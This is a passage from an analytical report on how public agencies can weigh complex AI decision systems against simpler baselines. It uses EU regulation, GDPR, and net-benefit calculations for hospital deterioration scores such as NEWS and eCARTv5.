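Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in credit assessment and critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. The Commission asked for them by April 2025, then by August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026.

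The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Once its high-risk duties apply, providers will have to manage risks and design their systems to be robust, but they will not have to show that a simpler system would have been worse. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust.

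Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The article applies to a one-line rule as well as to a neural network. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so an agency cannot always avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the score suggests.

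The GDPR also requires an organisation planning high-risk processing of personal data to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and to collect no more data than it needs for that purpose. This is the closest current EU law comes to requiring organisations to consider a simpler system. It restricts the complexity of the data pipeline more than that of the model. An office would have to justify adding a feed from the tax department, but it could replace its regression with boosted trees on the same inputs without collecting more data.

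### What is binding, and on whom

| Document | Force | What it asks about simpler options |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from CISA and partners | Voluntary | Consider established capabilities first |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative | Class techniques by whether existing safety methods suffice |
| Aircraft certification rules | Binding | Nothing directly, but simple systems are easier to approve |
| UK Government AI Playbook | Guidance | Check that AI is the right tool |
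| OMB's 2025 memo | Binding on US federal agencies | Compare AI with existing processes |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with most high-risk duties from December 2027 | No comparison, but simple written rules are exempt |
| GDPR | Binding | Justify the data used |

These documents leave out much of the public sector. If Michigan's unemployment agency bought a successor to MiDAS today, OMB's memo would not apply, because the agency belongs to a state. The security agencies' guidance is for operators of physical infrastructure, and EU law does not apply to Michigan's agency. The agency could sign the contract without comparing the new system to a simpler one, unless state law or its own managers required it.

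## How can a public body judge the tradeoff?

An agency can compare a new system with a simpler one even if no law requires it to. If the systems raise alarms about people, the agency needs to know how many people each one assessed, how many alarms were correct and how many were false. It also has to judge how much harm a false alarm does. It can then score both systems on the same scale and calculate how often the complex one could fail before the simple one became the better choice.

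### Net benefit

AUROC measures how well a model ranks people, but it takes no account of what happens to them afterwards. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure that does in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They called it net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of people assessed, TP is the number of correct alarms (true positives), FP is the number of false alarms, and p is the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. If ward staff think it is worth checking any patient whose chance of deteriorating is 5% or more, p is 5%.

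The weight p/(1 − p) follows from that choice. Suppose that checking a patient who is about to deteriorate does good B, and checking one who is fine does harm H. For a patient whose risk is exactly p, the expected good and harm are equal, so pB = (1 − p)H, and H/B = p/(1 − p). At p = 5%, this is 1/19, so the ward is willing to make 19 unnecessary checks to reach one patient who needs help.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. Correct alarms are the income, false alarms are the spending, and p sets the exchange rate. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to 7 correct alarms per 100 people with no false alarms.

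The right p depends on what staff do when the alarm sounds. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer has a p of 10%. The right p can be lower if the alarm only prompts a quick check by a nurse. It also falls as treatment improves. If a drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients, it is worth taking at a heart attack risk of 10% or more. If it prevented a fifth of them, the threshold would be 5%.

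Because people disagree about p, analysts usually calculate net benefit for a range of values and plot the results as a decision curve. They also plot two crude alternatives, acting on everybody and acting on nobody, and the second always has a net benefit of zero.

Net benefit also depends on whether the predicted risks are accurate, which AUROC does not measure. If a program divided every predicted risk by ten, the AUROC would stay the same because the ranking of patients would not change. But a doctor would tell a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer that his risk was 4%, and the man would probably decline the biopsy.

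### Three ward scores on one scale

The hospital study by Edelson and colleagues provides the counts for a worked example. It covers 362,926 admissions, and 16,693 of the patients deteriorated. One of the study's limits is its authors' stake in eCART. The three scores performed as follows at the moderate threshold.

| | Admissions with an alarm | Correct | False | Net benefit per 1,000, p = 2% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
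|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS | 115,301 | 14,055 | 101,246 | 33.0 | 24.0 | 7.7 |
| eCARTv5 | 73,761 | 13,989 | 59,772 | 35.2 | 29.9 | 20.2 |
| Epic index | 121,471 | 13,685 | 107,786 | 31.6 | 22.1 | 4.7 |
| Alarm for everyone | 362,926 | 16,693 | 346,233 | 26.5 | −4.2 | −60.0 |

For NEWS at p = 5%, the net benefit is 14,055/362,926 − (101,246/362,926) × 1/19 = 0.0387 − 0.0147 = 0.0240, or 24.0 per 1,000 admissions.

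eCARTv5 leads by 5.8 per 1,000 at that p, almost entirely because it raises fewer false alarms. It caught 66 fewer patients than NEWS and raised 41,474 fewer false alarms, so NEWS would be the better score only for a ward willing to make more than 628 unnecessary checks for each extra patient caught. The Epic index raised more alarms than NEWS and caught fewer patients, so at this threshold it loses whatever the value of p.

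A manager can check the useful range of a score without plotting a curve. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a score beats having no alarm when its PPV is higher than p, and beats an alarm for everyone when the share of cases among the people it did not flag is lower than p. Of the admissions that NEWS flagged, 12.2% ended in deterioration, compared with 1.1% of those it did not flag. NEWS is therefore worth using if p lies between 1.1% and 12.2%. For eCARTv5, the range is 0.9% to 19.0%.

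### How much failure the lead can absorb

Edelson and colleagues published the counts but did not calculate net benefit or estimate how much failure would erase eCARTv5's lead. This report adds the break-even calculation, which rests on strong assumptions.

Suppose eCARTv5 silently produces nothing for a share f of the time, and nobody falls back on the paper chart. Its net benefit shrinks in proportion, and at p = 5% it falls level with NEWS when

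(1 − f) × 29.88 = 24.04

This gives a break-even share, f, of about 19.5%, or 71 days a year. Over a five-year contract, one unnoticed fault lasting nearly a year would cancel the advantage. The break-even share is about 6%, or 22 days a year, at p = 2%, and about 62% at p = 10%. The Epic index has no break-even share because it is worse than NEWS even when it never fails.

The calculation assumes that NEWS never fails, which is reasonable for a paper chart but not for software that computes NEWS from the same data feeds. It also assumes that failures are spread evenly across patients and that staff respond equally well to both scores. A correct alarm counts the same whether it comes an hour or a day before the patient deteriorates, although NEWS gave the longer median warning at this threshold. The result also depends on how common deterioration was at these hospitals.

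If the broken model raised its usual number of alarms at random instead of falling silent, the break-even share at p = 5% would hardly change, at 19.0%. Noticing the failure matters far more. If staff spotted the fault and switched to NEWS for half of the time the model was broken, the share would rise to about 33%. If they always switched at once, eCARTv5 could never do worse than NEWS in this calculation.

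The 62% figure is inflated because it compares eCARTv5 with NEWS at a poorly chosen threshold. A ward with a p of 10% should not call staff at 5 NEWS points, where barely more than 10% of alarms are correct. If both scores use their high threshold, which is 7 points for NEWS, the net benefit is 18.6 for NEWS and 24.6 for eCARTv5, and the break-even share falls to about 24%. At p = 5%, the high threshold is also slightly better for both scores, and the share falls from 19.5% to about 17%. At p = 2%, the moderate threshold is better for both, so the share stays at 6%.

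A smaller gain in accuracy leaves much less room for failure. In the earlier benefits example, 500 checks a month find 130 overpayments with the vendor's model and 125 with the regression. With p at 10%, the net benefits are 88.9 and 83.3 overpayments a month. If a silent fault made the vendor's choices no better than chance, the checks would find only about 20 overpayments a month. The vendor's model would lose its advantage over the year if the fault lasted more than about 17 days.

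### Name the harm, then build the baseline

Before it looks at any product, the agency should write down which harm it wants to prevent, what staff will do when an alarm is raised, and what burden that action places on someone who did not need it. It should also confirm that the law allows the action. Robodebt would have failed this legal check, because an unlawful debt is unacceptable whatever the value of p.

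The agency can then agree on a range for p. Vickers and colleagues warn that researchers often work backwards, finding where their model does best on the curve and recommending that threshold. People who could be wrongly flagged should help set the range, because officials may misjudge their views. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which people who were not on benefits systematically overestimated how much recipients trust AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for realistic answers.

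The next step is to build the simple baseline well. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers at Google, Zinkevich advises teams not to be afraid of launching without machine learning. His rule of thumb is that if machine learning would double a result, a simple rule will achieve half that gain. He recommends a simple first model because most of the early work is getting the right data to the right place, and because its results provide a baseline for later models. But he prefers machine learning to a complicated set of rules, which he considers unmaintainable, and the history of XCON supports this view.

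The baseline should have the same inputs as the more complex model where it can use them. On a ward, a points score would then include the 24-hour trends that eCARTv5 uses. The baseline should also be developed with the same effort. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers usually tune the settings of machine-learning models on the data but leave a traditional regression at its defaults. If a computer chooses the points, it can optimize them for the measure that matters, as *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) does for net benefit.

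### Five questions from Google's engineers

With a baseline in place, the agency can ask whether anything more elaborate is worth testing. Ross and Underwood (2020), in *ML for Operations*, address engineers who hope that machine learning will take over the tedious work of keeping large computer systems running. In slides on the same subject, the two Google engineers list the questions they asked about such projects:

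- Has anyone shown that it works in realistic live use?
- Is there enough data to beat simple rules by a significant margin?
- Can people label that data in practice?
- How expensive is it to build?
- How reliable is it likely to be?

They concluded that machine learning often solved the problem but cost more than the solution was worth. Simple rules were brittle and less flexible, but almost as good for many jobs. A model that sorted alerts, for example, might remove only about two-thirds of the false ones, which they considered poor value. The clear exception was autoscaling, which adds or removes computing capacity as demand changes. Machine learning suits it because demand follows a daily pattern, the monitoring system records whether each forecast was right, and the savings easily pay for the model.

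These verdicts are from 2020, and language models have since become much better at reading messy records, so they are more dated than the questions behind them. The question about labels is especially useful to public bodies. A hospital can get the labels for a ward score from its own records, which include every death and every move to intensive care. A water company that forecasts tomorrow's demand will know tomorrow whether the forecast was right. But a benefits office gets labels only for the claims it investigates, which probably skewed Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check.

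### Test both on local and later cases

The agency should compare the two systems on its own cases, and on cases more recent than any used to build either system. Tests on the data used to build a system can greatly overstate its performance. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes a model with 20 random numbers as inputs, fitted to 500 patients, 50 of whom had the outcome. The model typically reaches an AUROC of about 0.70 on those same patients, although it would do no better than guessing on new ones.

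*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends four results as essential. These are the AUROC, a plot of predicted against actual risk, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the outcome. Buyers will often have to produce the net benefit and decision curve themselves. Hu and colleagues note that only one of the 71 studies in the 2019 review of regression and machine learning reported whether the model would improve decisions. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reports that few machine-learning studies in heart surgery include decision curves, and that a large comparison that did include them found machine learning had only a modest advantage over the established score.

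Chance can affect the result of a small local test. With 100 deteriorations among about 2,170 admissions, catching three more would raise a score's net benefit by 1.4 per 1,000 admissions, a quarter of eCARTv5's lead at p = 5%. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should still choose the option that looks better on average, just as someone hurrying home takes the bus route that has usually been quicker. That is sound advice when the two systems are equally easy to adopt, but an agency that would have to replace a working practice has reason to ask for a longer test.

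The number of alarms that staff can answer also matters. Singh, Shah and Vickers give a method for calculating net benefit when resources are limited in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*. In a simple version, suppose a hospital can answer only 200 alarms per 1,000 admissions. NEWS at 5 points raises 318, so if staff answer a random 200 of them, its net benefit at p = 5% drops from 24.0 to 15.1. eCARTv5 raises 203 and loses almost no net benefit. But the hospital could also set NEWS to 7 points, which would cost far less than buying a new system. At that threshold, NEWS raises 142 alarms and has a net benefit of 25.1.

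### Count what the extra complexity costs

For each data feed, supplier and stored password that the complex system adds, the agency can ask how it would notice a fault and how long the fault might last. Zinkevich recommends naming an owner for every input. He describes a table used by Google's app store that nobody had updated for six months, and says that refreshing it raised the rate at which people installed apps by 2%. The agency also needs a separate list of what an attacker could read or do through each connection. Net benefit does not naturally account for the theft of a patient database, so limiting the system's access is better than inventing a number for the theft.

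Upkeep is easier to express on the same scale. At p = 5%, eCARTv5's lead over NEWS is worth about 111 unnecessary checks avoided per 1,000 admissions. For a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, that is about 2,200 checks, or about 740 hours at 20 minutes each. If the harm of a false alarm is mainly staff time, the hospital gains only if licensing, monitoring and repairing the system costs less than 740 hours of staff work. A hospital with 5,000 admissions would save about 185 hours, while the Yale New Haven group, with roughly 78,000 a year, would save about 2,900. Much of the upkeep is the same whatever the hospital's size, so a system that pays for itself in a large group can cost a small hospital more than it saves.

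The agency should then test the fallback. A hospital could switch off the complex score for a few hours on an ordinary weekday, without warning the ward but with a doctor watching for patients at risk. It would learn how long staff take to notice, whether they can still calculate NEWS by hand, and how many patients they can score in an hour. These facts determine whether the break-even share is closer to 20% or 33%.

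### Fix the result that would justify buying, and the result that would end it

Before seeing any results, the agency should write down what result would justify the complex system. A hospital might require a lead over NEWS of at least 3 per 1,000 admissions at every p from 3% to 8%, with each score at its best threshold, in a six-month test on its own wards. It could also require that no large group of patients do worse than under NEWS. In the Dutch register of government algorithms, the City of Amsterdam said it would determine at the end of its Smart Check pilot whether the new way of working was better for the city's people. That was the right question, but a team that has spent years on a model will find it easier to answer honestly if it has already specified how large the improvement must be.

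Conditions for withdrawal can follow a template from Google PAIR, a Google group that publishes advice on designing AI products. The team completes a sentence of the form "if this measure goes above or below this level, we will take this action". For a ward score, two such sentences might be:

- If the share of admissions with an alarm is below 15% or above 25% for a week, we will return to NEWS until we know why.
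- If net benefit over six months is lower than NEWS would have achieved, we will end the contract.

The first needs only a count of alarms, so it can catch a fault before anyone knows which patients deteriorated. The second requires the hospital to keep calculating NEWS in the background. Both need a named person with the authority to switch the system off, and a contract that the hospital can end.

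### Unknown failure rates, disputed harms and weak baselines

Agencies rarely know how often a system will fail. Underwood (2021), in *ML Outage Fable*, says that many incidents first become known in public. A trial period helps less than agencies might expect. If a hospital runs a system for 26 weeks and finds no fault, the usual 95% upper limit on the fault rate is 3/26 a week, so the system could still have a fault about every nine weeks. The trial would also miss any fault that nobody could see.

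The hospital can use the break-even share without knowing the failure rate. It only has to judge whether the rate could plausibly exceed that share. If weekly alarm counts would reveal a silent stoppage within two weeks, the model would have to stop more than five times a year to reach 71 days. If nobody is counting, a single fault could last that long. The wrong heart-risk scores in British surgeries may have lasted seven years. An agency that can't say how it would notice a failure should assume that failures will last a long time.

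Some harms are hard to weigh against benefits. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* concedes that in most medical uses nobody can measure the gain from a correct decision or the loss from a wrong one. Net benefit needs only the ratio between them, but people can disagree about that too. Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can use a model to decide anything without a threshold. A predicted risk of 40% doesn't help a doctor who can't say whether that is high. The benefits office has already made such a judgement, whether or not anyone has written it down. It checks claims with a 15% chance of being wrong, so its p can't be above 15%.

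This reply works for checks and examinations, but not for every harm. A ratio can't justify accusing someone of fraud without evidence of intent, as Michigan's agency did. Net benefit is a total, so it can rise while false alarms become concentrated on women or people without citizenship. Legal rights are better treated as conditions a system must meet before the calculation starts, and the agency should calculate net benefit separately for each group. Hoessly adds that the result is arbitrary if p isn't tied to the real harms of a particular action. An agency that can't agree on even a rough range for p isn't ready to automate the decision with any system, simple or complex.

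A vendor or an enthusiastic project team can also make a complex system look good by comparing it with a weak alternative. For example, setting NEWS at 5 points for a ward with a p of 10% made eCARTv5 appear to be the better choice even if it were broken for more than half the year. They can also leave a regression untuned, withhold trend data from the simpler model, or compare the product with nothing. Hoessly advises comparing a new model with the established one where one is already in use, because comparing it only with "act on everybody" and "act on nobody" is not enough.

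The best protection against bias is to have someone with no stake in the purchase build the baseline. The vendor should be able to inspect the baseline but not set its threshold. Staff who prefer their own chart might also bias the test against the product by skipping the local tuning it needs, so the vendor should be allowed to prepare its own system properly.

### Conditions that favour each choice

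Google PAIR's guide lists jobs for which AI is probably better than rules, including understanding speech, recognising a whole class of things in photographs, and spotting rare events that change over time, such as credit-card fraud. Ross and Underwood rated a similar job, detecting intruders in computer systems, as difficult. The availability of labelled examples may explain the difference. Cardholders report charges they did not make, so a bank gets a constant supply of labelled fraud, while a company may not be attacked often enough to train a model. Benefit fraud is closer to intrusion detection in this respect, so public bodies have reason to be cautious about vendors who point to success in banking.

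A complex system is the better choice when no simple method can do the job, as with reading mammograms. For tables of records, it needs to outperform a well-built baseline on recent local cases, across the whole agreed range of p, by enough to outweigh its likely failures and upkeep. This is most likely in a large organisation that already records the outcomes of many cases, has engineers to monitor the data feeds, and has a fallback that staff have practised.

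The simple system is the better choice when the complex system's lead is small, when labels are scarce or come only from past suspicions, or when a fault could go unnoticed for months. PAIR also favours rules where people need complete transparency, or where the harm from an error would outweigh the benefit of a slightly higher success rate. The simple system is the better choice for the benefits office, because a fault lasting less than three weeks a year would cancel the small lead of its vendor's system.

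If the complex system does better than the baseline at some reasonable values of p and worse at others, its benefit is unproven, and the agency can keep the baseline and test again when it has more cases. Based on the published figures, a large hospital group with a p near 5% has good reason to try eCARTv5 and keep NEWS running as a backup. A small hospital with no one to monitor the data feeds would probably do better with NEWS, with the alarm threshold set at 7 points if its staff can't keep up with the alarms at 5.
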